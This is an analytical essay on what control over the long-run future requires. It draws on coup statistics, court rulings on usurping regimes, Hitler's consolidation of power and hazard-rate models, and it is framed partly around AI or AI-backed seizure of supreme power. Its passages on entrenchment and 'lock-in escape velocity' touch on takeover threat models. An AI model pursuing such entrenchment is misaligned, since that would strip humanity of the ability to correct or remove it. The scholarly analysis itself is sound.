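# Persistence and Reversibility as Conditions for Control over the Long-Run Future

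## What control over the long-run future means

Control over the long-run future is the ability to decide how civilisation develops over centuries, millennia or longer, and to reliably bring about what one has decided. The idea comes up in writing about world government and now also about advanced AI, where researchers ask whether an AI system, or a few people commanding AI systems, could take supreme power over everyone else. Two properties affect whether such power reaches the long run. Persistence is how long something lasts, whether the ruler, their power, their goals or the effects of their actions. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo it later. Simple cases cast doubt on the assumption that control over the future involves lasting power and irreversible results.

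Suppose someone commands every army, court, bank and data centre in the world for one day. The next morning she loses power, and she never regains it. Did she control the future?

The answer depends partly on what she did that day and partly on what "control" means. She could have ordered a public holiday or a nuclear war, which would have had very different lasting effects.

### Setting goals and getting them

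Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that the literature on losing control of AI mostly discusses the failure to constrain an AI system and often leaves control undefined. They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. They define a goal as a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires.

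Each qualifier excludes something. Nobody gains control by aiming at faster-than-light travel, because it is physically impossible, or by aiming to win a fair lottery, because nobody can do so reliably. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever people do. This last exclusion matters a good deal for claims about the far future. If some feature of civilisation a thousand years from now would have come about under any ruler, its arrival is no evidence that a particular ruler controlled it, however much she wanted it.

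Chin and colleagues leave the standard of reliability to context. An engineer may want a machine to run 95 per cent of the time, while a traveller expects to arrive unless something extraordinary happens. It is unclear what standard would apply to an outcome ten thousand years away.

Control, on this account, requires four things. The person or group must be able to set and reset goals. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. There must be enough capacity to counter whatever disturbances arise, which the cybernetician Ross Ashby called requisite variety. And any subordinates must have goals that do not conflict with the goals at the top. Capacity includes timing, since a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm, however powerful the heater. A ruler who issues a decree and never revisits it has a similar problem, unless she leaves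 behind an arrangement that does the sensing and correcting for her.

The definition mentions only setting and achieving goals, but Chin and colleagues take the ability to set goals to include the ability to replace them. Their example is a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. She can change her route, book a later flight or, if extreme weather is waiting at the destination, give up the trip. Each change to a lower-level goal protects a higher-level one (the flight, the holiday, her safety). A tourist who cannot deviate from the original route misses the flight and loses the holiday. The ability to change plans matters even more over centuries, because technology, climate and popular belief will all change, and nearly every specific plan will run into something that blocks it. Someone who could choose only once would depend entirely on that first choice having been right.

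However, they do not think a person loses control of a goal just because she cannot change it. She can stay in control of a goal she no longer has reason to want, but she loses control of the higher-level goals it used to serve.

That fits a more formal distinction they draw. Let *g* be a goal and *s* a system for pursuing it, where a system can be any mix of people, machines and institutions. The function *f*(*g*, *s*) returns "yes" when the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. Someone is in control *of a particular goal g* if she has some system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. She is in control *without qualification* if she can set goals freely and *f* returns "yes" for every pair of goal and system she settles on. "Control over the long-run future" could therefore mean control of one feature of the far future, such as whether people ever settle other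 planets, or the ability to choose among far futures generally. The first is much more limited, and the two are easy to confuse.

Control is the ability to choose among possible outcomes, to change that choice, and to bring about the chosen outcome reliably. This definition follows Chin and colleagues but makes the power to change the choice explicit. It is still unsettled whether that power must last as long as the outcome.

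### Two dates in every claim about power

A claim about power over the long-run future must specify two times, whereas everyday claims about power specify one or none. The first, *t*₁, is when someone holds the power, and the second, *t*₂, is when the outcome occurs. The full claim is that at *t*₁, A can determine whether X happens at *t*₂. For example, a government that buries nuclear waste this year has power this year over what people will find underground ten thousand years from now.

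Formal theories of power do index their terms to time. Balzer (1992) starts from causation, behaviour, intention and preference among a set of human actors, and treats each as relative to time. This does not by itself distinguish *t*₁ from *t*₂, but stating the difference requires it.

Once the dates are separate, there are two ways for A to determine a far-off outcome. A might hold power briefly and early, and do something whose effects last until *t*₂, in which case A needs no further power. Or A might hold power continuously and determine the far future through a series of decisions, each governing only the next few years, in which case no single decision needs to have effects that last beyond the decade.

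The claim is also about an ability, so it can be true of someone who never uses it. The woman who commanded the world for a day had power over the year 3000 if she could have given an order that would have settled how that year goes, whether or not she gave it.

A long gap between the dates makes it easy to mistake luck for power. *Power and Luck* (2012) discusses the work of the political theorist Keith Dowding, who measures power by how likely someone is to get what she wants by acting, across every possible world that is the same as the actual one except for other people's preferences. Someone who gets her way only because everyone happens to agree with her is lucky, and this luck doesn't add to her power. Dowding calls the ability to bring about outcomes, or help bring them about, "outcome power", and the ability to do so by deliberately changing other people's incentives "social power".

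When *t*₂ lies centuries after *t*₁, most of those other people do not exist yet at *t*₁. Dowding's test then becomes very demanding, because X would have to happen even if every generation in between wanted something else. By this test, a king whose religion survives for a thousand years because each generation finds it congenial was mostly lucky in his descendants. That verdict may give him too little credit or too much, depending on how one views the role of the religion's schools. A ruler can exercise control by shaping what later people want, and the test leaves out that effect because it varies their preferences by stipulation. It is better at preventing the opposite error of crediting a dead ruler with everything that later people chose for their own reasons.

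### Singletons and decisive strategic advantages

Two terms associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom often come up in discussions of supreme power and AI, and both can sound as if they mean permanent rule.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can, among other things, prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody else can threaten, or a moral code that has spread everywhere and that people enforce on one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach.

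Lasting power is part of this concept only up to a point. The ability to prevent any threat to one's supremacy is an ability to last, for as long as one has it. The natural reading is that a singleton can deal with the threats it faces while it is a singleton, and that whether it can still do so in later centuries is an empirical matter. If "any threat" literally included threats a million years off, a singleton could end only by its own choice or by some natural disaster. Bostrom does not seem to mean this, because at the end of the note he adds, as a separate possibility, that a singleton once formed "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies enabled it to stop internal challengers from emerging. The "might" would be odd if permanence already followed from the definition. Some later summaries insert the word "permanently", which claims more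 than Bostrom did.

Bostrom (2017), in a paper on openness in AI development, leaves out the clause about threats and defines a singleton as a regime with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top, in which the world has solved its major coordination and bargaining problems. He also distinguishes a singleton from the capture of the future by a small group. Under a singleton, many human wills might shape the future together or narrow interests might capture it, so a person can consistently want a singleton while opposing capture. The term therefore describes how decisions at the top are coordinated, but leaves open whose wishes count and, in the later version, how long the arrangement lasts.

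By contrast, an agent can have a decisive strategic advantage before it rules anything. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes it as strategic superiority great enough for an agent to achieve complete domination of the world. Bostrom uses the term for the position of an AI system that has got far ahead of all the others. Neither use of the term requires the lead to last. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Even if this was a decisive strategic advantage, it did not lead to an American world government, and the monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

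The word "domination" can still imply persistence. EA Forum's entry suggests that dominating the world may be a much higher bar than being able to destroy it, "perhaps requiring unassailability by existing or future attacks". On that reading, someone who was supreme for only a day never dominated the world, and their advantage was not decisive. The entry also makes decisive advantage relative to circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An advantage that is decisive now could likewise lapse as other people catch up.

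Bostrom points out that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up. A temporary advantage might become lasting power this way, but the agency would have to take that further step and succeed at it. Of the two concepts, then, only the singleton, as defined in 2005, is durable by definition, and even that definition doesn't require permanence.

### Three conditions and four cases

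The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *The Concept of Power* that a formal definition faithful to the ordinary meaning of "power" would be hard to apply in concrete research, so people would adopt different working definitions for different problems. If he was right, it is more useful to examine the conditions people might attach to control over the future, and which cases meet each one, than to search for a single correct definition.

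1. Holding power at a moment. At some *t*₁, A has supreme power. Nothing follows about the day after.
2. Keeping it. A holds supreme power from *t*₁ up to some later date, which might be a decade away or might never come. What has to survive is itself unclear, since a leader can die while her party rules on, and a party can rule on after dropping every goal it began with.
3. Closing off later change. Some outcomes that were open before are unreachable afterwards, either for everyone except A or for A as well. Writers on "lock-in", roughly an event that leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely, have this condition in view.

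Keeping power and closing off change can occur separately, even though staying in power usually involves stopping other people from taking it. A ruler can stay in power for centuries while revising everything, or make a change permanent a week before losing power.

Death shows the separation most clearly. Chin and colleagues count it as a complete loss of the ability to set goals, and they say the same of a coma, although the patient still exists and may recover. The dead ruler's control has ended in the sense that she can make no more choices, but the control she had at *t*₁ may still have reached a *t*₂ after her death.

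Later change can be closed off even if no one rules. Chin and colleagues observe that people can lose control through AI's disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control. Outcomes can likewise become unreachable without anyone intending it.

Four imaginary cases pull the conditions apart.

- The ruler for a day holds supreme power from one midnight to the next and then loses it. Her successors undo everything she did, and history takes the course it would have taken without her.
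- The founder also rules for a single day, but he uses it to fix one thing permanently, such as a charter that machines will enforce on every later society. He dies that night, and nobody after him can change what he fixed.
- The permanent ruler takes power and never loses it. On any day of its reign it could reverse its policies, start on a different course or give its power away.
- The accident has no ruler in it. A chain of events that nobody chose, perhaps a war that began with a false alarm, puts most of the futures once open to civilisation out of reach for good.

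## Seizing power and keeping it

The ruler for a day does not seem to have controlled the future, since nothing she did lasted. An obvious explanation is that she did not keep her power, and that anyone whose power others can take away controls only the present. If so, even people who seize power completely do not control the long-run future until they have made themselves very hard to remove.

### The argument against momentary power

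The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. If other people can remove someone from supreme power, a later holder can undo what she did.
2. If a later holder can undo what she did, she does not settle how the long-run future goes.
3. Someone who does not settle how the long-run future goes does not control it.
4. So someone whom other people can remove does not control the long-run future. At most, she controls the present.

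Premise 1 is true of much that governments do, since a successor can repeal a tax or reopen a border. It is false of deaths in war and the extinction of a species, which no successor can undo. The founder is also a counterexample, because his charter is permanent. The ruler for a day left nothing behind because her orders were easy to reverse. A short reign makes that more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since building something that outlasts its builder usually takes more than a day.

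Premise 2 depends on what "can" means. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right one September morning in 1967, after years of preparation. Most countries have never switched. Someone who picks the side of the road for a new country has therefore probably picked it for a very long time, although any later parliament could reverse the choice. She would not have settled the matter by Dowding's test, because the choice would have to survive generations that wanted the other side. She may well have settled it by Chin and colleagues' looser standard of reliability. The premise is more plausible if "can undo" means "can undo with an effort that someone might actually make".

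Reversal takes control away from a ruler only if the later holder of power is someone else. If a permanent ruler cancels on Tuesday what she ordered on Monday, Monday's order settled nothing, but she has lost no control. She controls the far future through the whole series of her decisions, and she has to stay in power to make them. Someone who rules for a day and whose orders are all reversible makes only the first decisions in such a series, and later rulers can undo them.

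Taken strictly, the argument also denies control in cases where people would normally recognise it. A prime minister who could lose a confidence vote next week is removable, yet people would normally say that she controls next year's budget, because Parliament will probably keep her and nobody can unspend the money. It would be much stranger to say that she controls the budget sixty years from now. The time between holding power (*t*₁) and the outcome (*t*₂) is much longer in that case, and every added decade brings more elections, deaths and rivals. So the argument works better as a claim about degree. The further away an outcome is, the less a removable holder of power controls it, unless she does something that her successors cannot or will not reverse.

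### Power to entrench, left unused

Suppose generals and engineers show the ruler for a day how to stay in power for good. The plan is sound, she understands it, and everyone whose help she needs would obey. She turns it down, calls an election and leaves office, and her successors undo everything she did.

According to the argument, she controlled only the present, because other people could remove her. But they could remove her only because she let them. At noon she could have decided who would rule in the year 3000, much as someone with a match and the only copy of a letter can decide whether anyone will ever read it.

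Premise 3 is mistaken because it treats failing to settle the future as being unable to settle it. By Chin and colleagues' definition, she already controlled who would rule in the year 3000, since the engineers' plan was available and would have worked. Someone might object that she had only the ability to *acquire* control, just as a person who could learn Mandarin cannot yet speak it. But whether someone has an ability depends on the date of the performance. The same person may well already have the ability to give a speech in Mandarin in ten years' time, if lessons are available and they would reliably finish them. The year 3000 likewise leaves plenty of time for intermediate steps.

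Another reply, that her control was gone once she went home, is correct about the next day but doesn't show that she had no control at noon.

Persistence still matters despite the objection. Her control at noon was her ability to make her power, or its effects, last. If her plan could not have worked, she would have been an ordinary ruler for a day who overestimated her position. The argument therefore survives in a weaker form: a holder who *could not have made* either her power or its effects last controls only the present. Control over the long-run future requires this ability, but she need not use it.

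When someone gives up power, it is hard to tell whether they could have kept it. Nobody observes what would have happened if they had tried to stay, and people who step down have reason to exaggerate how much power they gave up. In Mauritania, for example, officers overthrew President Taya in 2005, and the coup leaders barred members of the military from running in the elections that followed. They had enough power to exclude themselves, but that doesn't show they could have ruled for thirty years. The arrangement they left lasted only until another coup in 2008. The best available check on claims that someone could have kept power is how long people who seized it have usually done so.

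### Seven days in office

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. Of the 457 attempts the paper records in 94 states, 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded.

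Powell and Thyne took their one-week rule from earlier researchers and call it "somewhat arbitrary". They considered the political scientist Rosemary O'Kane's alternative, that a coup succeeds if it installs a government of the conspirators' choosing. They grant that this is stronger in theory, but object that conspirators, like the officers in Mauritania, do not always want to govern. To apply O'Kane's rule, a researcher also has to know what the conspirators wanted, and conspirators nearly always claim to want democracy and freedom.

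Choosing between these rules is like choosing whether to define control by goals or by tenure. Under the seven-day rule, plotters who wanted only to depose a president, and who did so and returned to barracks after three days, would count as a failure, whereas a junta that wanted to rule for a generation and collapsed on the ninth day would count as a success. The week is useful mainly as evidence of whether the group gained power at all. On the first morning nobody knows which units will obey, but a group that is still giving orders a week later probably did gain power. When soldiers attempted a coup in Niger on 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne added the attempt to their list the same day and put off coding the outcome.

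Later counts have not changed the estimated success rate much, although they differ widely in the number of coups. The working paper *coups and regimes* takes 491 attempts from the updated data, of which 245, or about half, succeeded. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* gives the period for those successes as 1950 to 2024. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a separate dataset at the University of Illinois, lists 443 successful coups, 352 unsuccessful attempts and 205 conspiracies between 1945 and 2023. The success rate is about 56 per cent, excluding the conspiracies.

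A longer threshold would not change the number of attempts and could only reclassify successes as failures. The number reclassified depends on how quickly new regimes fall. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years. The median was eight years for military regimes and for personalist ones, where a single leader has wide discretion over policy and appointments.

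So if success meant lasting eight years instead of a week, about half of the military and personalist regimes would fail. This fraction does not apply directly to the 227 successful coups, because some coups replace a leader but leave the regime in place, and some autocracies begin when an elected government arrests its opponents. But it does show roughly how much a longer threshold matters. The 50 per cent success rate measures how often seizures of power survive the first week, and far fewer would count as successes if they had to last a few decades.

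Military regimes had a yearly chance of failing (a hazard rate) of about 13 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for monarchies. Royal families have usually settled who will succeed the ruler, whereas officers who have just seized power have not, and have shown that force can decide it. A criterion that counted only long-lasting power would therefore also select for certain kinds of ruler.

A longer threshold also requires specifying who or what must last. Over a week, the plotters, their regime and their form of government usually survive or fall together, but over decades one can outlast another. When assassins killed the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same inner circle, and Geddes and colleagues count this as one continuous regime. When Idi Amin overthrew Milton Obote in Uganda in 1971, one autocracy replaced another, with a different ethnic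 group and a different institution in charge. Typical durations in their comparison therefore depend on what is being measured, and are longest for an unbroken stretch of autocracy under any regime.

| What has to last | Typical duration in autocracies |
|---|---|
| The leader | about 7 years (average time to ouster) |
| The regime | 14 years (median) |
| Autocracy of any kind | 23 or 28 years (medians from two datasets) |

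These figures are relevant to the case of a ruler who chooses not to entrench herself. Most autocrats presumably wanted to stay in power, and many had years to arrange it. On this record, a new dictator who believed he could control the succession for centuries would have been badly mistaken. Dictators also have a strong reason to hold on to power. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 per cent of personalist dictators faced exile, prison or death on losing office, compared with 37 per cent of leaders of dominant-party regimes. A dictator who gives up power voluntarily may fare better than one ousted by rivals, but he can't be sure of that when deciding whether to leave.

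All these rulers governed single countries, and they faced both deputies who might turn on them and rival foreign powers. We can't use the same numbers to estimate how long a ruler of the whole world would last.

### When courts accept a new regime

Judges have to decide whether a seizure of power has succeeded, because people's liberty and money depend on the answer. If officers annul the constitution and their minister jails someone days later, a court must say whether the minister had any authority to do so.

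The best-known test of whether a revolution has created a new legal order comes from the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen, in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945). He thought that a legal order is valid only as long as it is effective, meaning that people generally behave as it requires. Revolutionaries who replace a constitution and secure general obedience have therefore created a new valid order, though Kelsen did not specify how long the obedience must last. If the revolutionaries fail, the old order still stands and their acts are treason.

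Pakistan's Supreme Court applied this idea in *State v Dosso* in October 1958, after President Iskander Mirza annulled the constitution. The judges treated the annulment as a revolution, and Chief Justice Muhammad Munir wrote that the essential condition was "the efficacy of the change". They ruled twenty days after Mirza's proclamation, and General Ayub Khan forced Mirza out that same night. Martial law continued under Ayub, so the new order was in a sense effective, as the court had found, even though Mirza had lost power.

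In *Asma Jilani v Government of the Punjab* (1972), Pakistan's Supreme Court overruled its own decision in *Dosso* and rejected the idea that success in seizing power is enough to make a regime lawful. It called General Yahya Khan, who had taken over in 1969, a usurper, but only after he had resigned following Pakistan's defeat in the war that created Bangladesh. The court still upheld some of his government's acts, because treating everything since 1969 as void would have caused chaos.

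A case decided between these two involved a new regime that had firm control but also an active rival. In November 1965 Ian Smith's government in Southern Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence without Britain's consent. It kept detaining Daniel Madzimbamuto under emergency powers that had lapsed, and his wife sued. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the colonies, decided *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke* in July 1968.

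By then Smith had governed for two years and eight months. The Rhodesian chief justice, Hugh Beadle, had found that the regime was in effective control and seemed likely to remain so, but was not yet established firmly enough to be fully lawful. The Privy Council held that it was not a lawful government for any purpose. The majority accepted that many lawful governments began in revolutions and coups, and saw no reason to disagree with the results in *Dosso* and in a similar case from Uganda, where the chief justice had described the government as "well established" and without a rival. But Britain was still trying to regain Rhodesia, and nobody could be certain whether it would succeed. The judges reasoned that if the usurper were already the lawful ruler, the ousted government would be acting against the lawful ruler by trying to regain power.

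How long a government had held power therefore mattered less than whether anyone with a claim to power was still contesting it. Twenty days had been enough in Pakistan, while nearly three years were too few in Rhodesia. The Privy Council's ruling had little practical effect, because a Rhodesian court later decided that it could keep working only if it treated the Smith government as lawful. Still, the Privy Council was wise not to predict the outcome, since a British governor took charge of the territory in December 1979 and it became independent as Zimbabwe the following April. Amin overthrew Uganda's "well established" government, led by Milton Obote, in 1971.

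Fiji's judges added the condition that the people must accept the new government. After a coup in May 2000, the military purported to abolish the constitution, and an interim civilian government took office. The Court of Appeal of Fiji ruled on that government's legality in March 2001, in *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad*. According to the court's own summary, printed in the NZ Herald, the government had to prove that it was in firm control and that the people had truly acquiesced in its rule. The judges said that control was not in question. But they found no direct evidence of acquiescence, and they refused to infer it from people's passivity when the government had ruled only briefly and had suppressed public protest. IACL-AIDC Blog's *Landmark and Limitations* (2019) describes the test as the absence of a rival government plus acceptance by the people, and reports that the government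 met neither condition, but the court's own summary is the better source on control.

In the Fijian test, time matters as evidence of whether people accept a government. Several years of quiet while people are free to protest would show much more than a few months of quiet under a ban on demonstrations, which shows little. No fixed period would be enough, because a government could suppress dissent until the period ended without showing anything about consent.

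These courts asked whose orders counted as law at the time, not whether the regime would last for decades or centuries. For that purpose, it is enough that one group is in charge and nobody has a serious prospect of displacing it soon. A court can be right about this even if the regime falls within five years, as Obote's did.

### What outlives a fallen regime

Other cases, of regimes that no longer exist, bear directly on the premise that a later holder of power can undo what an earlier one did.

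Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, overthrew its president in January 1917, brought in a new constitution that June, and left the country in August 1919. His government fell the next month. The restored government passed a law annulling every contract Tinoco's executive had made with private persons, along with certain large banknotes it had issued. Britain objected on behalf of an oil company that held a concession and a bank that held 998,000 colones in those notes. The two countries took the dispute to William Howard Taft, then Chief Justice of the United States. The United Nations has published his award as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923).

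Britain argued that Tinoco had governed the whole country peacefully, without a rival and with the people's acquiescence, so his government's obligations still bound Costa Rica after he left. Costa Rica replied that his had never been a government in the relevant sense and that Britain had never recognised him. Taft quoted the jurist John Bassett Moore, who wrote that foreign powers deal with a *de facto* government (one that rules in fact, whatever its legal title) once it is established enough to give "reasonable assurance of its permanence". Moore also wrote that a restored government is generally liable for the usurper's acts.

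Taft accepted the British view of the regime. Casebriefs, a site of summaries for law students, gives his holding as that a government that has established itself and kept up a peaceful administration does not have to conform to the previous constitution. Tinoco's regime met this standard after a little over two and a half years in power. Britain still lost on the substance of both claims. According to a digest of the award reproduced in Probe International's *Odious Debts* (1988), Costa Rica did no international wrong by voiding the bank's transactions, which were "full of irregularities". The oil concession failed because it lacked an approval that Tinoco's own constitution required.

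After the American Civil War, courts had to decide which acts from four years of rebel state government were valid. The US Supreme Court held in *Texas v. White* that measures necessary to peace and good order, such as those on marriage, inheritance and the transfer of property, were generally valid despite coming from an unlawful government, but that acts in support of the rebellion were void. Lord Pearce, who dissented in the Rhodesian case, would similarly have upheld acts required for the ordinary running of the country, provided that they did not help the usurpers or impair citizens' lawful rights. English judges were sometimes much stricter. The case comment *De Facto Officials and Usurpers* describes *Adams v. Adams*, in which the court refused to recognise a Rhodesian divorce because the judge who granted it had taken office after the declaration of independence.

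Under the more lenient rule, a later government cannot lawfully undo everything, but the acts that survive are mostly ones that any government would have performed. Texans would have married and inherited land whether or not their state had joined the Confederacy. Many of these surviving acts were close to foregone conclusions, which nobody controls. The courts struck down the acts that depended on the rebels having power, especially those that helped keep them in power. In law, the premise is therefore mostly right about the acts that would distinguish one ruler's influence from another's. It is much less reliable about physical facts, which no court can annul.

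### Moscow in 1991 and Germany in 1933–34

The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 already held most of the offices that matter in a coup, including those of vice-president, prime minister, defence minister and head of the KGB. They isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea and announced a state of emergency on 19 August, the day before several republics were due to sign a treaty loosening the union. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, called on people to resist, and crowds gathered around the Russian parliament. Troops did not storm the building, and by 21 August the coup had collapsed.

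Powell and Thyne code the attempt as a failure because the plotters deposed Gorbachev for only three days. But more time would have given them little control without obedience, and their short stay is mainly a sign that they never had it. They held the top posts, but the people below them would not carry out the crucial orders, unlike the subjects of the ruler for a day, who all obey until midnight. Many brief seizures in the historical record may, like the one in Moscow, have been incomplete from the start, which would make them poor tests of whether complete power that lasts a day amounts to control.

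The attempt still had large and lasting effects. It discredited the Communist Party and hastened the break-up of the Soviet Union, which ceased to exist that December. The plotters had acted to prevent the break-up. They helped determine the course of history, in that it would probably have gone differently without them, but they did not control it.

Adolf Hitler eventually held far more power than he had when President Paul von Hindenburg appointed him chancellor on 30 January 1933. At first, only two other Nazis sat in the cabinet. Hindenburg could dismiss him, and three chancellors had lost the job since the previous May. Conservatives in the government expected to manage him. If they had removed him that February, he might have been a minor figure in the history of the Weimar Republic.

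Hitler removed the obstacles one after another. After a fire at the parliament building, a decree of 28 February 1933 suspended civil liberties and let the police hold opponents without trial. The Enabling Act of 23 March allowed the cabinet to make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. In July the government made the Nazi Party the only legal party. At the end of June 1934 Hitler had the leaders of his own paramilitary force and other rivals killed, including his predecessor as chancellor. When President Hindenburg died on 2 August, Hitler took over his powers, and soldiers swore an oath of personal loyalty to Hitler the same day.

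The person with the clearest legal power to dismiss Hitler was now gone, and the organisations that might have forced him out had either disappeared or submitted. The seven-day rule would not capture any of this change. Powell and Thyne would not count his appointment as a coup, since it was legal and their data begin in 1950, but if the rule were applied anyway, he would have passed it on 6 February 1933, before he had taken any of these steps. Over the next eighteen months he became harder to remove, which is what matters under the argument against momentary power.

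A provision for reversing a grant of power does little if only the holder of that power can invoke it. The Enabling Act was due to expire after four years, or sooner if another cabinet replaced the existing one. Neither limit had any effect, because the people who benefited from the act also controlled its renewal.

Hitler's regime lasted twelve years, slightly less than the median for the autocracies that Geddes and colleagues later studied. He had made himself nearly impossible for Germans to remove, but he then went to war with countries strong enough to remove him. In September 1945 the Allied occupiers repealed the Enabling Act and other central Nazi laws, but they could not undo the murder of millions of people.

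## How long control must last, and what must last

How long Hitler's control lasted depends on whether one means the man, his power, his aims or the results of what he did.

### The holder, the power, the goals and the effects

These four things often last for different lengths of time. A person can live for decades after losing power. Mikhail Gorbachev resigned as Soviet president in December 1991 and lived until 2022. Power can also last beyond the death of the person who first held it. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, although the first of its three leaders died in 1994.

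An institution can keep its money and authority after it has stopped serving the goals behind it. Jakob (2022), in *Visualizations of the significance*, takes an example from the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The founders of ScotsCare, a charity for Scots in London, set it up when Scots there were poor and suffered discrimination. That is no longer true, so the founders would presumably want the charity to do something else, but it cannot change course. The founders, who are now dead, are in a similar position to Chin and colleagues' tourist, who cannot leave her original route.

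Goals can also outlast the power of the people who held them. In the essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill discusses the American founders, who wrote liberal values into the US Constitution. They lost their power long ago, but their values have survived in a recognisable form and gained influence.

Finally, effects can last even when nobody has the power or the wish to maintain them. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. According to MacAskill, it killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had vanished from Europe by 1350. Its absence today does not depend on anyone suppressing it.

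MacAskill thinks that the persistence of values, including values that contain a method for their own revision, matters much more than the persistence of any individual or regime. He is probably right about how good the future will be, because a successor who shares a ruler's values will tend to do what she would have done. But for someone to control an outcome, her life, power and goals need to last only if the outcome depends on them. The continued absence of Cathars depends on none of these, whereas a constitution depends on people in each generation who want to keep it and are strong enough to do so. The Jacobites wanted the Stuarts back on the British throne for decades after 1688 but were never strong enough to restore them.

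### A constant risk of ending

The simplest model of persistence keeps the hazard rate, *h*, the same every year, however old the thing is. To last *t* years, it has to get through one year *t* times in a row, which has probability (1 − *h*)^*t*. When *h* is small, this is very close to

exp(−*ht*).

At a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, a regime has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. Even monarchies, which failed at about 2 per cent a year in Geddes and colleagues' data, would have about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting a thousand years at that rate.

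A regime has even odds of lasting a million years if its hazard rate is about 0.00007 per cent a year (ln 2 ÷ 1,000,000). The philosopher David Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, cites an estimate that asteroids more than a kilometre wide hit the Earth about once every 600,000 years. If every such impact ended the regime in power and nothing else could, a regime would have only a 19 per cent chance of lasting a million years.

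Power and goals can have different hazard rates. Suppose a dynasty has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of losing power and a 1 per cent chance of abandoning its founder's goals. Considering each risk alone, the dynasty has a 61 per cent chance of still ruling after 500 years, but less than a 1 per cent chance of having kept the goals. If the risks are independent, the rates add, so an outcome that needs both has a hazard rate of 1.1 per cent, and making the dynasty even harder to overthrow would barely reduce it.

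The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has applied this sort of arithmetic to humanity as a whole. In a critical reply, *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), Richard Yetter Chappell quotes Schwitzgebel's claim that humanity can't survive a risk of 1 in 100 per century for a million years. At that rate, the chance of surviving that long would indeed be less than 1 in 10^43, but the conclusion depends on being sure of the rate. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in Schwitzgebel's rate, and gives a 10 per cent chance to a rate close to zero, should give humanity about a 10 per cent chance of lasting a million years, nearly all of it from the possibility that the rate is very low.

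This kind of uncertainty also makes the hazard rate appear to decline with age. When fragile and durable regimes start out together, the fragile ones tend to fall first, so a regime that has lasted 500 years is more likely than a new one to be durable, even if it has not become any safer over time.

### When the risk falls

A regime's hazard rate might really fall, for instance because it gets better at staying in power. The chance that it lasts until time *t* is exp(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard up to *t*. The regime is certain to end eventually if *H* grows without limit, but it has some chance of never ending if *H* levels off.

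A falling hazard rate does not guarantee that *H* levels off. Suppose that a regime's yearly hazard rate is 1 divided by its age, so that it is 1 per cent at age 100 and 0.1 per cent at age 1,000. A regime that has reached 100 then has a 10 per cent chance of reaching 1,000 and a 0.01 per cent chance of reaching a million. These chances are far better than they would be at a constant 1 per cent, but the regime will still fall eventually.

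MacAskill describes how leaders might lower their own hazard rate. Suppose the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will keep power for another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because power that was secure only for a short time becomes power that might last indefinitely. A group might also entrench more over time, first securing only its own position and later fixing particular laws.

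How well this works depends on what "very likely" means in each period. Suppose first that the leaders always have a 90 per cent chance of getting through the next period. Ten periods add up to 10,230 years, and the chance of surviving all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Now suppose instead that the chance of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The chance of surviving every period is then

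0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …,

which converges to about 81 per cent. Most regimes of this kind would never fall.

| Time in power | Constant hazard of 1% a year | 90% success in every period | Chance of failure halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 70 years | 50% | 73% | 83% |
| 310 years | 4.5% | 59% | 82% |
| 10,230 years | practically 0 | 35% | 81% |
| 1.3 million years | practically 0 | 17% | 81% |

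All three regimes look the same after ten years, so an observer could learn very little from a decade of success about which one she was watching. With 90 per cent success in every period, the yearly risk halves from one period to the next, because the same risk is spread over twice as many years. That decline is too slow to save the regime, which is certain to fall eventually. If the chance of failure also halves from one period to the next, the yearly risk falls to a quarter of its previous level each period, and the regime's total risk over all time is limited. More than half of that risk comes in the first decade.

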